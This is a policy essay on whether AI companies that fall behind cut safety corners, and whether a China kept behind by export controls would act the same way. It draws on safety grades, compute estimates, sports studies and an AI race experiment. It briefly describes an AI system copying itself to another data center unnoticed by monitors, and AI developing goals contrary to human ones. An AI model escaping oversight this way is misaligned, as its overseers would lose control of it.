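# Does the behavior of trailing AI companies predict how a trailing state would act?

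## The inference from trailing companies to trailing states

At the end of 2026, three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build the most capable AI systems. Other American companies, including Meta and xAI, are some way behind, as are Mistral in France and a group of Chinese developers that includes DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and Z.ai. The leader is whichever company or state has the most capable systems at a given time. A trailing actor is a company or state whose best systems are less capable than the leader's.

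A company that falls behind loses customers, investors and staff, and a state that falls behind may fear for its economy or its military position. Both have reason to hurry, and one way to hurry is to cut corners, which here means developing or releasing a system faster by accepting less testing, weaker safeguards or less security. Some American companies appear to have done this while catching up. In arguments about US policy toward China, people sometimes extend this pattern to countries, reasoning that a China kept behind in AI would take risks that it would not take if it were in the lead. This reasoning depends on three claims.

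1. Trailing companies cut more corners than leaders do.
2. They cut corners because they are behind, and not because of something else about them.
3. Being behind would push a state in the same direction.

Anyone can check the claims about companies, at least roughly, against what companies have done. The claim about states, which is the one in question here, has much less direct evidence. It could be true even if the company evidence is irrelevant, because a state might turn reckless when behind for reasons that no company shares.

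### Why the inference matters for export controls

Training and running a large AI model takes a great deal of computing power, or compute, which comes from specialized chips housed by the tens of thousands in data centers. Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, told TIME that compute is "arguably the single biggest driver of AI progress". American companies, above all Nvidia, design the best of these chips. Since 2022 the US government has used export controls, which forbid certain sales abroad without a license, to keep the most advanced chips out of China. The US and its allies also restrict sales of the machines that make them.

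Chinese companies have gotten around the controls by buying smuggled Nvidia chips and by renting others in data centers outside China, where the rules did not apply. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted the renting, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post that draws on reporting by The Information. Data centers in Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil now need a license to host advanced chips for Chinese users.

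Advocates of tighter controls want a long lead. Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper published in May 2026, called for measures that could keep American models 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 study by Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows China, describes another argument from the same camp, that the US can safely slow its own frontier development only if China slows down too. Opponents such as Nvidia's Jensen Huang usually answer that tighter controls push China to make its own chips sooner.

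The inference from trailing companies supports a different objection to controls. If a wider gap makes the trailing side reckless, controls would give American developers more time to be careful but lead Chinese developers, now further behind, to spend less time on care. A long lag also would not make Chinese systems harmless. A Chinese model 18 months behind the frontier in mid-2028 would match the best American models of the end of 2026, and American models could already find and exploit unknown software vulnerabilities without human guidance in the spring of 2026.

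Anthropic expects the opposite effect. It thinks a close race tempts companies in both countries to skip precautions and makes governments reluctant to regulate, so a long lead is safer. Both effects could occur at once, with the leader relaxing as its lead grows while the trailing side becomes more desperate. Race models (mathematical accounts of rivals who choose between speed and safety) are one way to work out which effect is stronger. Anthropic's claim about close races is a prediction based on incentives. The company also competes with Chinese developers and stands to gain commercially from the policy it recommends.

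### What trailing companies have done

xAI, Meta and Google supply the usual examples of haste while catching up. xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without publishing a safety report alongside it. Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 with open weights, meaning that it published the model's parameters for anyone to download, run and alter, safeguards included. Google, which OpenAI's ChatGPT had caught off guard, launched its chatbot Bard in March 2023 after a manager overruled a staff risk evaluation that found it unready, Bloomberg reported the following month.

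The broadest comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. Seven outside experts graded nine companies against absolute standards, using evidence the institute had gathered up to June 3 from public documents, benchmark results, news reports and answers to a questionnaire. The evidence covered 37 indicators in six areas, including tests for dangerous capabilities, published safety frameworks and protection for whistleblowers. The experts weighed the indicators within each area as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades on a scale where an A is worth 4.0. The American companies' scores appear below beside those from the previous year's edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

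| Company | July 2025 | July 2026 | Grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.32 | D+ |
| xAI | 1.23 | 0.65 | F |

The ranking fits the claim that trailing companies cut more corners. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google took the top three places, and every other company, whether American, Chinese or European, scored well below them.

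The changes over time fit less well with the idea that being behind is the main cause of low safety grades. Between the winter 2025 edition and July 2026, Meta climbed from sixth place to fourth while xAI dropped from fourth to seventh, though both were still trailing. As late as December 2025, *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) had listed both among the worst performers on existential safety, the index's term for readiness to control systems that match or exceed human abilities. Google placed third for safety in the same month that *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous analyst, put Google's models behind the best Chinese ones on a popular capability index. If being behind were the main cause, Google and Meta should both have been falling in the safety rankings.

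Some of this movement may be due to paperwork, since Meta returned the institute's questionnaire and xAI, for the first time, did not. The institute concedes that it has trouble telling poor transparency from poor practice, because companies control what they disclose. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* noted that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of its graders share its concerns. Mistral, which came last, objected that the method penalizes open weights. The grades are probably good enough to show that xAI discloses and promises far less than Anthropic does, but they are weaker evidence about how much testing each company does in private.

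Leading companies have also loosened their commitments. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their systems approached specified danger thresholds, and that some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, but only if well-resourced developers in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time under verifiable terms. Neither committed to move first. So a leading company can feel pressure from those behind it, as one would expect from Anthropic's argument about close races.

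Founders' attitudes to risk, company age and product type could also explain the whole pattern. Five American companies are too few to separate those causes from the effect of being behind.

### Three meanings of "China"

When people say that China is behind, or that China would cut corners, they may mean the leadership, the ministries or the AI companies. The leadership is the small group around Xi Jinping at the top of the Communist Party, which sets priorities. The ministries and agencies write the rules, hand out money and licenses, and run the security services. The companies train the models and decide, within those rules, when to release them. The Party and the government together are usually called the party-state. The term does not include DeepSeek or Moonshot, however much influence officials have over them. Anthropic's paper describes Chinese laboratories as under the Party's "jurisdiction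 and control", which makes it easy to treat the leadership, the ministries and the companies as one actor.

The companies are the ones short of chips. Chan told a US House committee in April 2026 that this was due partly to export controls and partly to a lack of capital: Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent roughly $80 billion in 2025 alone. Parekh reports that Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model largely on Nvidia chips in data centers outside China, and has dropped a planned $150 million deal for more of these chips in Indonesia.

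Beijing has made the shortage worse by blocking imports of Nvidia chips and pressing companies to buy Chinese ones. These policies make more sense for a leadership that expects a long contest and cares more about having its own chip industry than about the next model than for one determined to catch up by any means. In any case, the companies want American chips more than their government wants them to have them, so evidence of how desperate one is doesn't show how desperate the other is.

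The meaning of "China" also affects how different the two groups in the inference are. If it means the AI companies, the inference is from trailing companies in one country to trailing companies in another, under different laws. If it means the leadership, the inference is from businesses that can run out of money to a party-state with an army and a tax base.

### How far behind China is at the end of 2026

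Two measures describe how far a trailing actor is behind the leader. The compute gap is the ratio of the AI computing power available to the two actors. The capability lag is the number of months the trailing actor takes to match what the leader's models could do. China's compute gap is large and its capability lag is fairly short.

The most widely quoted figure for compute compares one Chinese company with one American company. In its May paper, Anthropic cited an analysis of company roadmaps in which Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, produces 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Epoch AI, a research group that does not sell models, reached nearly the same number for 2026. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimated that Huawei would make 1.5 million chips to Nvidia's roughly 6 million, and that its flagship chip has about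 a seventh of the performance of Nvidia's. That gives Huawei roughly 4% of Nvidia's total computing power. They expect Huawei to stay about four years behind until 2030.

Huawei's output, however, understates the compute Chinese developers can use, because they also buy and rent American chips. Rhodium Group compared all the AI compute installed in the US with all the compute available to Chinese companies and estimated a much smaller gap, six or seven to one in 2027 if enforcement stays loose. Strict enforcement against smuggling and foreign rentals, together with an end to licensed sales of Nvidia's H200 chip, would double that year's gap from six to one to twelve to one. That implies about half the compute Chinese companies would otherwise have in 2027 reaches them by those routes. Under the strict policy, the gap in 2030 would be between five to one and seventeen to one, depending on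 how quickly Chinese factories expand.

Satellite images can help check the size of individual data centers. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) counted the cooling units on the roofs of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia, inferred how much power the buildings could draw, and used that to estimate how many chips they held. The campus is probably one of the largest AI data centers in China. It has about 7% of the compute of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world, though the true figure for the campus could be less than half their central estimate or nearly double it.

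In a May 2026 report, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests models, put DeepSeek's V4 about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI (2026) estimated each model's ability from which test problems it solved, and V4 came out level with OpenAI's GPT-5. DeepSeek's own technical report gave a lag of three to six months, as the Council on Foreign Relations noted. Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. DeepSeek picked the ones it reported, while CAISI committed to its list in advance and included problems that no developer could have trained on. CAISI belongs to a government that is competing with China, but its result is close to Epoch AI's estimate that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen.

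Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, narrowed the lag behind American models by some measures. scaling01 found it less than two months behind on the Artificial Analysis index, which leans toward everyday coding and office tasks, and four to five months behind on a broader scale that accounts for test difficulty. Both figures measure how long ago American models were as good as K3 is now. scaling01 also projected that the fastest-improving Chinese developers would need nearly nine months to match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April. The gap was clearer in cybersecurity, where *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) records that K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company network, against 28.5 for the best American models.

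News reports often give the gap as a percentage, which makes it sound smaller. *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (The Next Web, 2026) put the difference between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3%. These are differences in test scores, and converting them to months requires knowing how fast the scores are rising. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins, called the gap "narrow and fragile" in the Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026).

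The most telling estimate for the end of the year comes from DeepSeek's own researchers. In internal discussions in October, Parekh reports, they put the lag at about three to six months and thought it could grow to nine if American companies managed to stop distillation, the training of a model on a stronger model's outputs to acquire some of its abilities. Ahmed (2026) also gave nine months as the upper figure in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Most current estimates fall between three and nine months, and all of them are based on released models. American companies have stronger models that they have not released, so the lag behind the best existing systems is probably longer.

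## The case that falling behind affects companies and states alike

We can't tell from the records of five American companies whether being behind causes haste, but there is a general reason to expect that it does. When most of the reward goes to the winner, a contestant that would lose by playing safe has reason to gamble, even if gambling makes its average result worse. This holds for athletes, companies and countries alike. If this reasoning is right, trailing companies and a trailing China would both be examples of how trailing contestants behave in general.

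### Why a trailing side gambles

Ice hockey offers a well-studied example. A team that is a goal down near the end of a game may replace its goalkeeper with an extra attacker, which leaves its net empty. Chicago Booth's *Why We Avoid ‘Sudden Death’ Situations* traces this move, known as pulling the goalie, to a 1931 game in which the Boston Bruins tried it unsuccessfully with a minute left.

A hockey team that pulls its goalie for an extra attacker less than doubles its chance of scoring and nearly quadruples its opponent's, according to the investment research firm CXO Advisory's summary of *Pulling the Goalie* (2018), a paper by the fund manager Clifford Asness and Aaron Brown of New York University. This worsens the team's expected goal difference, but it can still help a team that is behind, because losing by two goals is no worse in the standings than losing by one. The trailing team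 gives up almost nothing if its opponent scores and gains a great deal if it scores itself. A team that is already winning would be foolish to pull its goalie, because it would be putting its lead at risk.

*Scoring Strategies for the Underdog* (2011) treats risk as the variance of a team's final score. Suppose a team expects to lose by 10 points, and its results follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. It wins about 16% of the time. If a riskier style of play increases the expected loss to 12 points but raises the standard deviation to 15, the team wins about 21% of the time. If its opponent adopted the same style, with the same 2-point drop in its expected result, the opponent's chance of winning would fall from 84% to 70%.

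A World Economic Forum article (2017) uses business examples to illustrate the idea that falling behind encourages risk-taking. A drug company behind in a patent race may turn to riskier projects, and a money manager with poor returns may buy riskier assets. An AI developer might gamble by skipping tests or safeguards in the hope of catching up. A serious accident might ruin the attempt, but a developer that expected to lose anyway would have less to fear from one than the leader would.

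### How trailing contestants behave in practice

Weightlifting is a good place to look for this behavior because athletes announce the weight they will attempt before each lift, so researchers can measure how much risk an athlete chose separately from how well the athlete performed. A heavier announcement is riskier, since the athlete is more likely to fail and a failed lift counts for nothing. In *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, Genakos and Pagliero (2012) studied 41,550 attempts by 3,763 athletes at the Olympics and the World and European Championships between 1990 and 2006.

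Athletes announced heavier weights when they were behind than when they were leading. The effect was largest in sixth place, where they attempted 1.8 kilograms more than they would have in first, about half the usual increase from one attempt to the next. The effect shrank further down the ranking, and below 17th place athletes took no more risk than leaders did. Genakos and Pagliero think this is because lower-ranked athletes are less likely to catch up.

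An athlete's rank moved by an average of 6.4 places within a single competition, so Genakos and Pagliero could compare the same person in the same event at different ranks. This largely rules out the explanation that reckless athletes tend to end up behind. The evidence on companies includes no comparison of the same company at different ranks.

If AI developers behaved like weightlifters, the most dangerous position would be just behind the leader, and a wider gap would eventually make the trailing side more cautious. But the comparison is loose, because an athlete in 17th place has 16 people to overtake, while China has only the US ahead of it and would stay in second place however far behind it fell.

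Some evidence covers organizations too. Earlier studies that Genakos and Pagliero cite found that mutual funds with poor midyear results then made more volatile investments, and that losing soccer teams were more likely to make risky substitutions. But *Leading effect, risk taking and sabotage in two stage tournaments* reports a natural experiment with professional teams that did not support the theory's prediction that the side behind after the first stage would take more risk in the second because it had nothing to lose.

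Hockey coaches also gambled much less than they should have. Asness and Brown calculated that a team one goal down should pull its goalie with about six minutes left, but Newswise reported that professional teams were waiting until less than two minutes remained, and often only one. The Soviet coach, Viktor Tikhonov, didn't pull his goalie when his team trailed the US 4–3 in the last minutes of their 1980 Olympic game. One of his players later explained that they had never practiced it.

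Chicago Booth's explanation is that people avoid a risk of immediate failure even when taking it would improve their odds. Coaches have since become bolder. The Spokesman-Review's *Here’s why the Kraken and other NHL teams are pulling goalies earlier* quotes one who said many coaches were now comfortable pulling the goalie with three minutes left. Teams that pulled the goalie when down a goal tied the game 18.1% of the time in 2021, up from 13.5% in 2013–14. Professional teams took decades to get even halfway to the best strategy, although the score is public and they can practice the gamble every week, and a trailing AI developer knows much less about its odds.

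### An experiment with an AI race

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, modeled an AI race as a game in which racers either follow safety precautions, which take money and time, or ignore them. Ignoring them makes a racer faster by a factor *s* but brings a probability *p* of a setback that destroys its gains. In a short race for a large prize, if *p* is greater than 1 − 1/*s*, the racers as a group do better when everyone follows the precautions. But competition favors ignoring them until *p* exceeds 1 − 1/(3*s*). If ignoring precautions makes development 1.5 times as fast, those thresholds are 33% and 78%. When the risk is between the two, racers ignore the precautions even though they would all gain if everyone followed them.

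Han and colleagues apply the same equations to companies and countries. They assume that the two behave alike, so their model can't be evidence that they do. The model also gives every racer, including the leader, a reason to cut corners.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a version of this race for money. They recruited participants online, paired them at random and asked each to act as a company competing for technological supremacy. In every round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Each could see the other's choices from earlier rounds. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player who had moved further won 100 units of play currency, worth £2, and tied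 players split the prize.

Unsafe moves also earned more immediately. A player who chose Unsafe against a Safe opponent earned 2.4 units to the opponent's 0.6, two Unsafe players earned 2 each, and two Safe players earned 1 each. But Unsafe players risked a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, and a player's own risk was that maximum multiplied by the share of their moves that were Unsafe. Someone in the 60% group who chose Unsafe half the time had a 30% risk.

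Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, so a player who stayed behind until the end faced no penalty for recklessness. This gave trailing players a strong reason to gamble. In the 90% group, two players who always chose Unsafe would each expect to earn about 7 units over nine rounds, the expected length of a race, compared with about 59 each for two who always chose Safe. Participants in that group still chose Unsafe in 56% of their moves after the first round.

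Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered their prediction that people would play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also predicted that a player's general appetite for risk, measured by a choice among six coin-flip gambles, would affect how often that player chose Unsafe. Instead, the 60% and 90% groups behaved almost identically, and appetite for risk made no significant difference. The researchers added the 10% group after seeing the early results, and players in it did choose Unsafe more often, in 64% of moves.

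The finding in the paper's title comes from an exploratory analysis, one the researchers had not registered in advance. It covers 2,888 decisions that 338 participants made from the second round onward. In the version with the most controls, each step a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third when both players had chosen Safe in the previous round. The p-value was 0.048, just under the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. Without a control for the player's first move, the effect was smaller and not significant (p = 0.113).

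The effect also depended on what the players had just done. The table shows how the odds of choosing Unsafe changed with each step a player was behind, based on estimates from the version with the most controls.

| Moves in the previous round | Change in odds of choosing Unsafe, per step behind |
|---|---|
| Both players chose Safe | +34% |
| The player chose Safe, the opponent Unsafe | +8% |
| The player chose Unsafe, the opponent Safe | −16% |
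| Both players chose Unsafe | −19% |

Players who had just chosen Safe were more likely to switch to Unsafe if they were behind, while players who had just chosen Unsafe were, if anything, less likely to choose it again if behind. This dependence of the effect of position on a player's own last move was statistically significant (p = 0.011), although the paper does not test each row of the table separately. In simpler versions of the analysis, which assume that position has the same effect whatever happened in the last round, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often.

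Some of this may come from how the game works. Unsafe moves carry players forward, so people who like to play Unsafe tend to end up in front, which could hide a real tendency to gamble when behind. Controlling for a player's first move removes part of this problem, and the effect of being behind is stronger with that control. Still, Fernández Domingos and Han caution that their estimates are associations and don't isolate cause and effect, though their title makes a stronger claim.

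The opponent's last move was a better predictor. After a round in which a player had chosen Safe and neither side had a large lead, the odds that the player would choose Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just done so (p = 0.002). This effect was significant in all the main versions of the model that included it. In a separate model, which the researchers had registered to test appetite for risk, the opponent's last move and the player's position both fell just short of significance (p = 0.057 and p = 0.064).

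Fernández Domingos and Han then simulated a population of players with four fixed strategies: always Safe, always Unsafe, and two that copy the opponent's last move after opening with either Safe or Unsafe. The simulation roughly reproduced how often people in each group had chosen Unsafe, even though none of the strategies considers who is ahead. The researchers regard the copying strategies as rough stand-ins for a more complicated rule that includes position, but the group results can be roughly reproduced without such a rule.

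The experiment is therefore better evidence that people become reckless when their rivals are reckless than that falling behind makes them reckless. If states behaved the same way, China's caution would depend partly on how careful American developers appeared to be, and a longer American lead would not by itself change that.

The players also differed from the developers they represented. They were individuals, about 28 years old on average, playing against a stranger for a couple of pounds. A setback in the game hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an unsafe AI system could harm many people outside the organization that built it. A developer that bears only part of the damage has more reason to gamble than these players did.

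### The claim about nations that are slightly behind

*Catalyzing Crisis* (June 2024) argues that nations that "perceive themselves to be slightly behind" have historically taken the greatest risks to catch up in technology races. Bill Drexel and Caleb Withers wrote the report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They conclude that the American lead in AI may be a strategic advantage but also add to the overall risk of catastrophe, because Beijing believes it is behind.

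This generalization about history fits the weightlifting results, in which athletes just behind the leaders took the most risk. It also seems to fit China's position, since most current estimates put its lag at three to nine months. But Drexel and Withers name no particular race in the sentence where they make it. Supporting it would require comparing countries that were slightly behind with countries that were far behind or in the lead. A list of trailing states that had accidents would not be enough, since leaders have accidents too.

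Most of the reasons CNAS gives for expecting an AI catastrophe to start in China have little to do with being behind. It cites the Party's push to speed up AI development, its record of mishandling crises and its censorship of information about accidents. The last two would be just as worrying if China were ahead. It would therefore be hard to know whether trailing had caused an AI disaster in China.

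Drexel's work has also been used to support export controls. The subtitle of Joe's *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*, a newsletter post, suggests that restricting China's access to chips may make an AI disaster less likely. This is compatible with the claim that nations slightly behind are the most tempted to gamble, if controls leave China so far behind that it stops expecting to catch up. Weaker controls might keep it only slightly behind. The gap at which the temptation is greatest may also depend on how hostile the two countries are, as in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of technology races between states.

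### What has to be true for the inference to hold

The contest argument applies to states only if organizations choose roughly as individuals do. A weightlifter decides alone and bears the result, good or bad. In a company or a ministry, the people who approve a gamble may gain little if it succeeds and lose their jobs if it fails. They might prefer to fall behind slowly, which is easier to blame on someone else or on a shortage of chips. Hockey coaches may have waited so long to pull their goalies for a similar reason, since a goal into an empty net looks like the coach's fault. An organization can also be bolder than its members if one powerful person makes the decision and others bear the consequences. The evidence from funds and sports teams is too mixed to show which tendency is more common.

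Taking a gamble when behind also makes sense only if second place is worth much less than first. In hockey, a narrow defeat and a heavy one count the same. But trailing AI companies still have customers, and a country with the second-best AI systems can use them in its factories and its army. A trailing side gains less from a gamble when it has more to lose. Many people in both governments talk about AI as a race with a single winner, though, and if Chinese leaders believe that, they may act on it whether or not it is true.

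Finally, the trailing side has to believe that a gamble could still win. Cutting corners on safety may not give it much of a chance. A developer that is eight months behind and skips a month of testing is still seven months behind, and has to skip it again with the next model to keep that gain. Less testing also does little to relieve a shortage of chips, which is the main thing holding Chinese developers back. A larger gamble could look more attractive, such as letting AI systems do most of the research on their successors with little human supervision. If a trailing state thought this could take it past the leader within months, it would have much the same reason to gamble as a hockey team that is a goal down with a few minutes to play.

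## The case that states differ, for better or for worse

Under the contest argument, a trailing state acts like any other contestant that is about to lose. Many people who study China or AI policy reject that comparison, but for opposing reasons. Some think a trailing state has less reason to gamble than a trailing company, because it can wait, copy the leader and benefit from AI without having the best models. Others think it is more dangerous, because it can steal, use force, hide its accidents and overrule its own regulators.

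Few of these writers set out to compare states with companies. They were usually arguing about American safety laws, chip sales or Chinese politics, so applying their views to the inference from companies to states often requires a step they did not take.

### Why a trailing state might gamble less

Fast following means letting the leader pay for discovery and then copying what works. Scott Alexander described it as China's AI strategy in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten, November 2025). The essay divides the competition into three levels: compute, models, and applications. Alexander estimated that the US then had about ten times as much compute as China, which was worth a lead of one to two years.

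On this account, China expects to need about ten years to catch up in chips and accepts that its models will be somewhat worse until then. It hopes to keep the lag to one or two years instead of four or five by smuggling chips and stealing American techniques. It plans to make up for the lag by putting AI into robots, drones and missile targeting faster than the US does.

A country with this plan has little reason to rush out an untested model, since it never expected to have the best one. A company would find the plan harder to follow, because its customers can switch to a better model within a day and its investors may not wait ten years. Alexander was asking whether safety laws would make the US lose its lead, not whether China would be careful, but if the plan is real, one would expect less haste at the frontier.

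It is uncertain whether China's leadership is really content to follow. Alexander says the account comes mostly from personal conversations, though two other analysts had reached similar conclusions. The same post also mentions a Chinese debate over whether the country can put safety first without losing to the US, and a leadership content to follow would have less need for that debate.

Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, told Congress that Chinese policymakers want AI to improve manufacturing, health care and government services, and aren't aiming for artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches human experts in most fields. Chan described three other races that matter more to China: getting good results from scarce chips, spreading cheap models around the world, and building AI into robots and vehicles. Osaji (2026), in *China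 Is Running a Different AI Race*, similarly argued that Beijing doubts that the country with the most powerful model will necessarily dominate. If so, Chinese leaders may not think they are losing, in which case they would lack that motive for a desperate gamble.

Chan thinks China chose these races partly because its companies lack chips and capital, while American Affairs suggests that the Chinese state may sincerely prefer them. A preference that comes from scarcity could change once the scarcity ends. China does treat chips as urgent. Chan compares the country's push for self-sufficiency in chips to the Manhattan Project, and China's latest five-year plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome export controls. Alexander thinks it is too clever to argue that a larger American lead would speed up this effort. Even if it did, building factories faster is different from testing AI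 systems less.

A state that cared little about the frontier might still cut corners in a race to spread AI, and the likely accidents would be in deployment. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) reports that China's "AI+" program aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Officials under pressure to meet such targets could put unreliable systems into hospitals or power grids. If a model has open weights, nobody can recall it after people have downloaded it.

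China could also be cautious because its leaders fear losing political control. Victor Shih, who studies Chinese elite politics at the University of California San Diego, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Xi Jinping’s paranoid approach to AGI, debt crisis, & Politburo politics* that the Party worries that someone, either abroad or inside the Party, will use AI to take its power. According to Shih, Ding Xuexiang, a vice premier whose responsibilities include cybersecurity, said in a speech at Davos that China couldn't go all out on AI without developing the brakes at the same time. A leadership that fears its own AI might want brakes whether it is behind or ahead, and Ding did not say that being behind makes China careful.

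Shih is "all but certain" that DeepSeek has a team that can shut its systems down, because every major Chinese internet company has one. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) describes a similar confidence in Beijing, where the government could respond to a rogue AI by shutting it down, cutting off the internet and detaining those responsible. That confidence could make officials complacent. If they believe they can always switch a system off, they have less reason to insist on testing it first.

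China's restraints on AI may also address the wrong problem. Lee argues that Americans debate safety versus speed, while the Chinese mostly debate the Party's control over information and social order versus speed. In September 2026, Chen Yixin, who heads the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, published an essay on AI risks that began with hostile forces using fake audio and video to stir up unrest. *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (The Straits Times, 2026) noted that the essay does not mention human extinction. Chen's remedies included stronger Party leadership and better monitoring, but not slower development.

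When asked what would make officials shut down an AI system, Shih gave the example of one producing material about Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement, faster than censors could remove it. People watching for such material might miss a system that copied itself to another data center but wrote nothing subversive.

Chinese institutions have started to discuss such dangers more openly. Lee reports that the latest governance framework from the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates online content, recognizes the risk of losing control of AI. In November 2026 the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that AI could develop goals contrary to human expectations and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet (jacquesthibs, *Trump on superintelligence*,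 2026). The *Qiushi* article did not call for slowing down. Alvin Wang Graylin, a former technology executive, is more hopeful. In *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, he told Lindsay that the idea that China wouldn't slow down if the US did is "complete BS".

The case for a patient China depends heavily on what Chinese leaders believe, and beliefs can change. Alexander infers that they don't expect superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person, because otherwise they would not be so relaxed about being a year or two behind. By the same reasoning, they would be alarmed if they came to expect it. Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, a reply to Alexander, calls China's disbelief in AGI "an unstable parameter" and points to the Party's record of quickly redirecting capital toward anything it thinks strategically important.

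Some Chinese companies already believe in AGI. For *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) interviewed a dozen specialists and found them less sure than they used to be that China isn't pursuing it. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics noted that DeepSeek and Moonshot both name AGI as their goal. Other researchers in China expect AGI to emerge slowly, through robots that learn from the physical world, according to Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab. People who expect that would see no final stretch in which a trailing side should take a desperate risk to catch up.

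Chorzempa also said that Chinese laboratories extend the fast-following idea to safety, believing they can rely on American companies' hard work on security and alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend). This belief gives them a reason to stay behind, since the leader meets each new danger first, but also a reason to do little safety research themselves. If American companies fail to solve a problem, or solve it and keep the method secret, a follower could have a dangerous ability without the remedy.

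### Why a trailing state might be more dangerous

Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley, both then at the Center for a New American Security, made the opposite case in *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (Foreign Affairs, 2023). The article opens with the 1986 Chernobyl accident. While the superpowers worried about nuclear war, a flawed reactor and operator mistakes at a power station caused the worst nuclear catastrophe of the Cold War. What Drexel and Kelley call "authoritarian crisis bungling" made it worse.

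In their interview with Joe, Drexel and Kelley explained why they expect something similar of AI in China. When a project goes wrong, the government suppresses the news, so the public learns nothing from the failure and stays enthusiastic. Kelley said that about 80% of Chinese people are more hopeful than worried about AI, compared with about 35% of Americans. With little public pressure for safety, the next project can take the same risks, a result Kelley called "disaster amnesia".

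People who might break this cycle have good reason to keep quiet. Kelley said Chinese authorities harassed, detained or discredited people who raised the alarm about COVID-19 in Wuhan, SARS in 2002 and HIV-contaminated blood in the 1990s. An engineer who found a serious flaw in a Chinese AI system might fear the same treatment. American companies hide problems too, but they do not control the courts or the newspapers.

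Drexel also cited He Jiankui, the scientist who edited the genes of human embryos. That case fits the complaint about a loose safety culture, but it is little evidence of how a state behaves when it's behind, because it involved one researcher's ambition.

Much of this would apply equally if China were ahead, as would most of the reasons in Drexel and Withers's later report. Kelley does mention a drive to go where more cautious Americans won't, and the *Foreign Affairs* article says that Beijing's desire to speed up progress has invited disaster before. Neither statement shows that the danger grows as China falls further behind.

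If China is accident-prone whether it leads or trails, it makes sense to keep it away from the most dangerous capabilities. Drexel called chip restrictions a step in that direction but warned that nothing was foolproof. Drexel also wanted the US to monitor Chinese AI laboratories, as it already monitors some Chinese nuclear, biological and space activities. But if a wider gap did make China more reckless, each skipped test would do more damage in a country that conceals the results.

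A trailing state can also do things that would land a company's managers in prison, such as stealing a rival's models, sabotaging its data centers or going to war. Daniel Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that security staff at leading AI companies assume China has already penetrated them and that "if they really wanted something, they could take it". Force is less likely, but it could tempt a state that thought the leader was about to become unbeatable. Sheehan told Thompson that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has described losing the AI race to China in roughly those terms. If Chinese leaders thought the same about an American victory, they would have a motive to prevent it. Sheehan doubts that superintelligence would give either country such an advantage and says nuclear security specialists find the idea hard to accept.

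Unlike a trailing company, which may sell AI to an army, a trailing state commands one. This is also a concern in China's case, because Lee finds little in the Chinese military's public doctrine to suggest that anyone there is pressing for restraint.

Finally, a state can overrule its own regulators. Lee writes that Chinese ministries have different priorities but all answer to the same Party center. Shih told Patel that when Xi Jinping states a preference, officials follow it or risk losing their jobs. If Xi decided that catching up was urgent, a regulator who wanted another month of testing would have nobody to appeal to.

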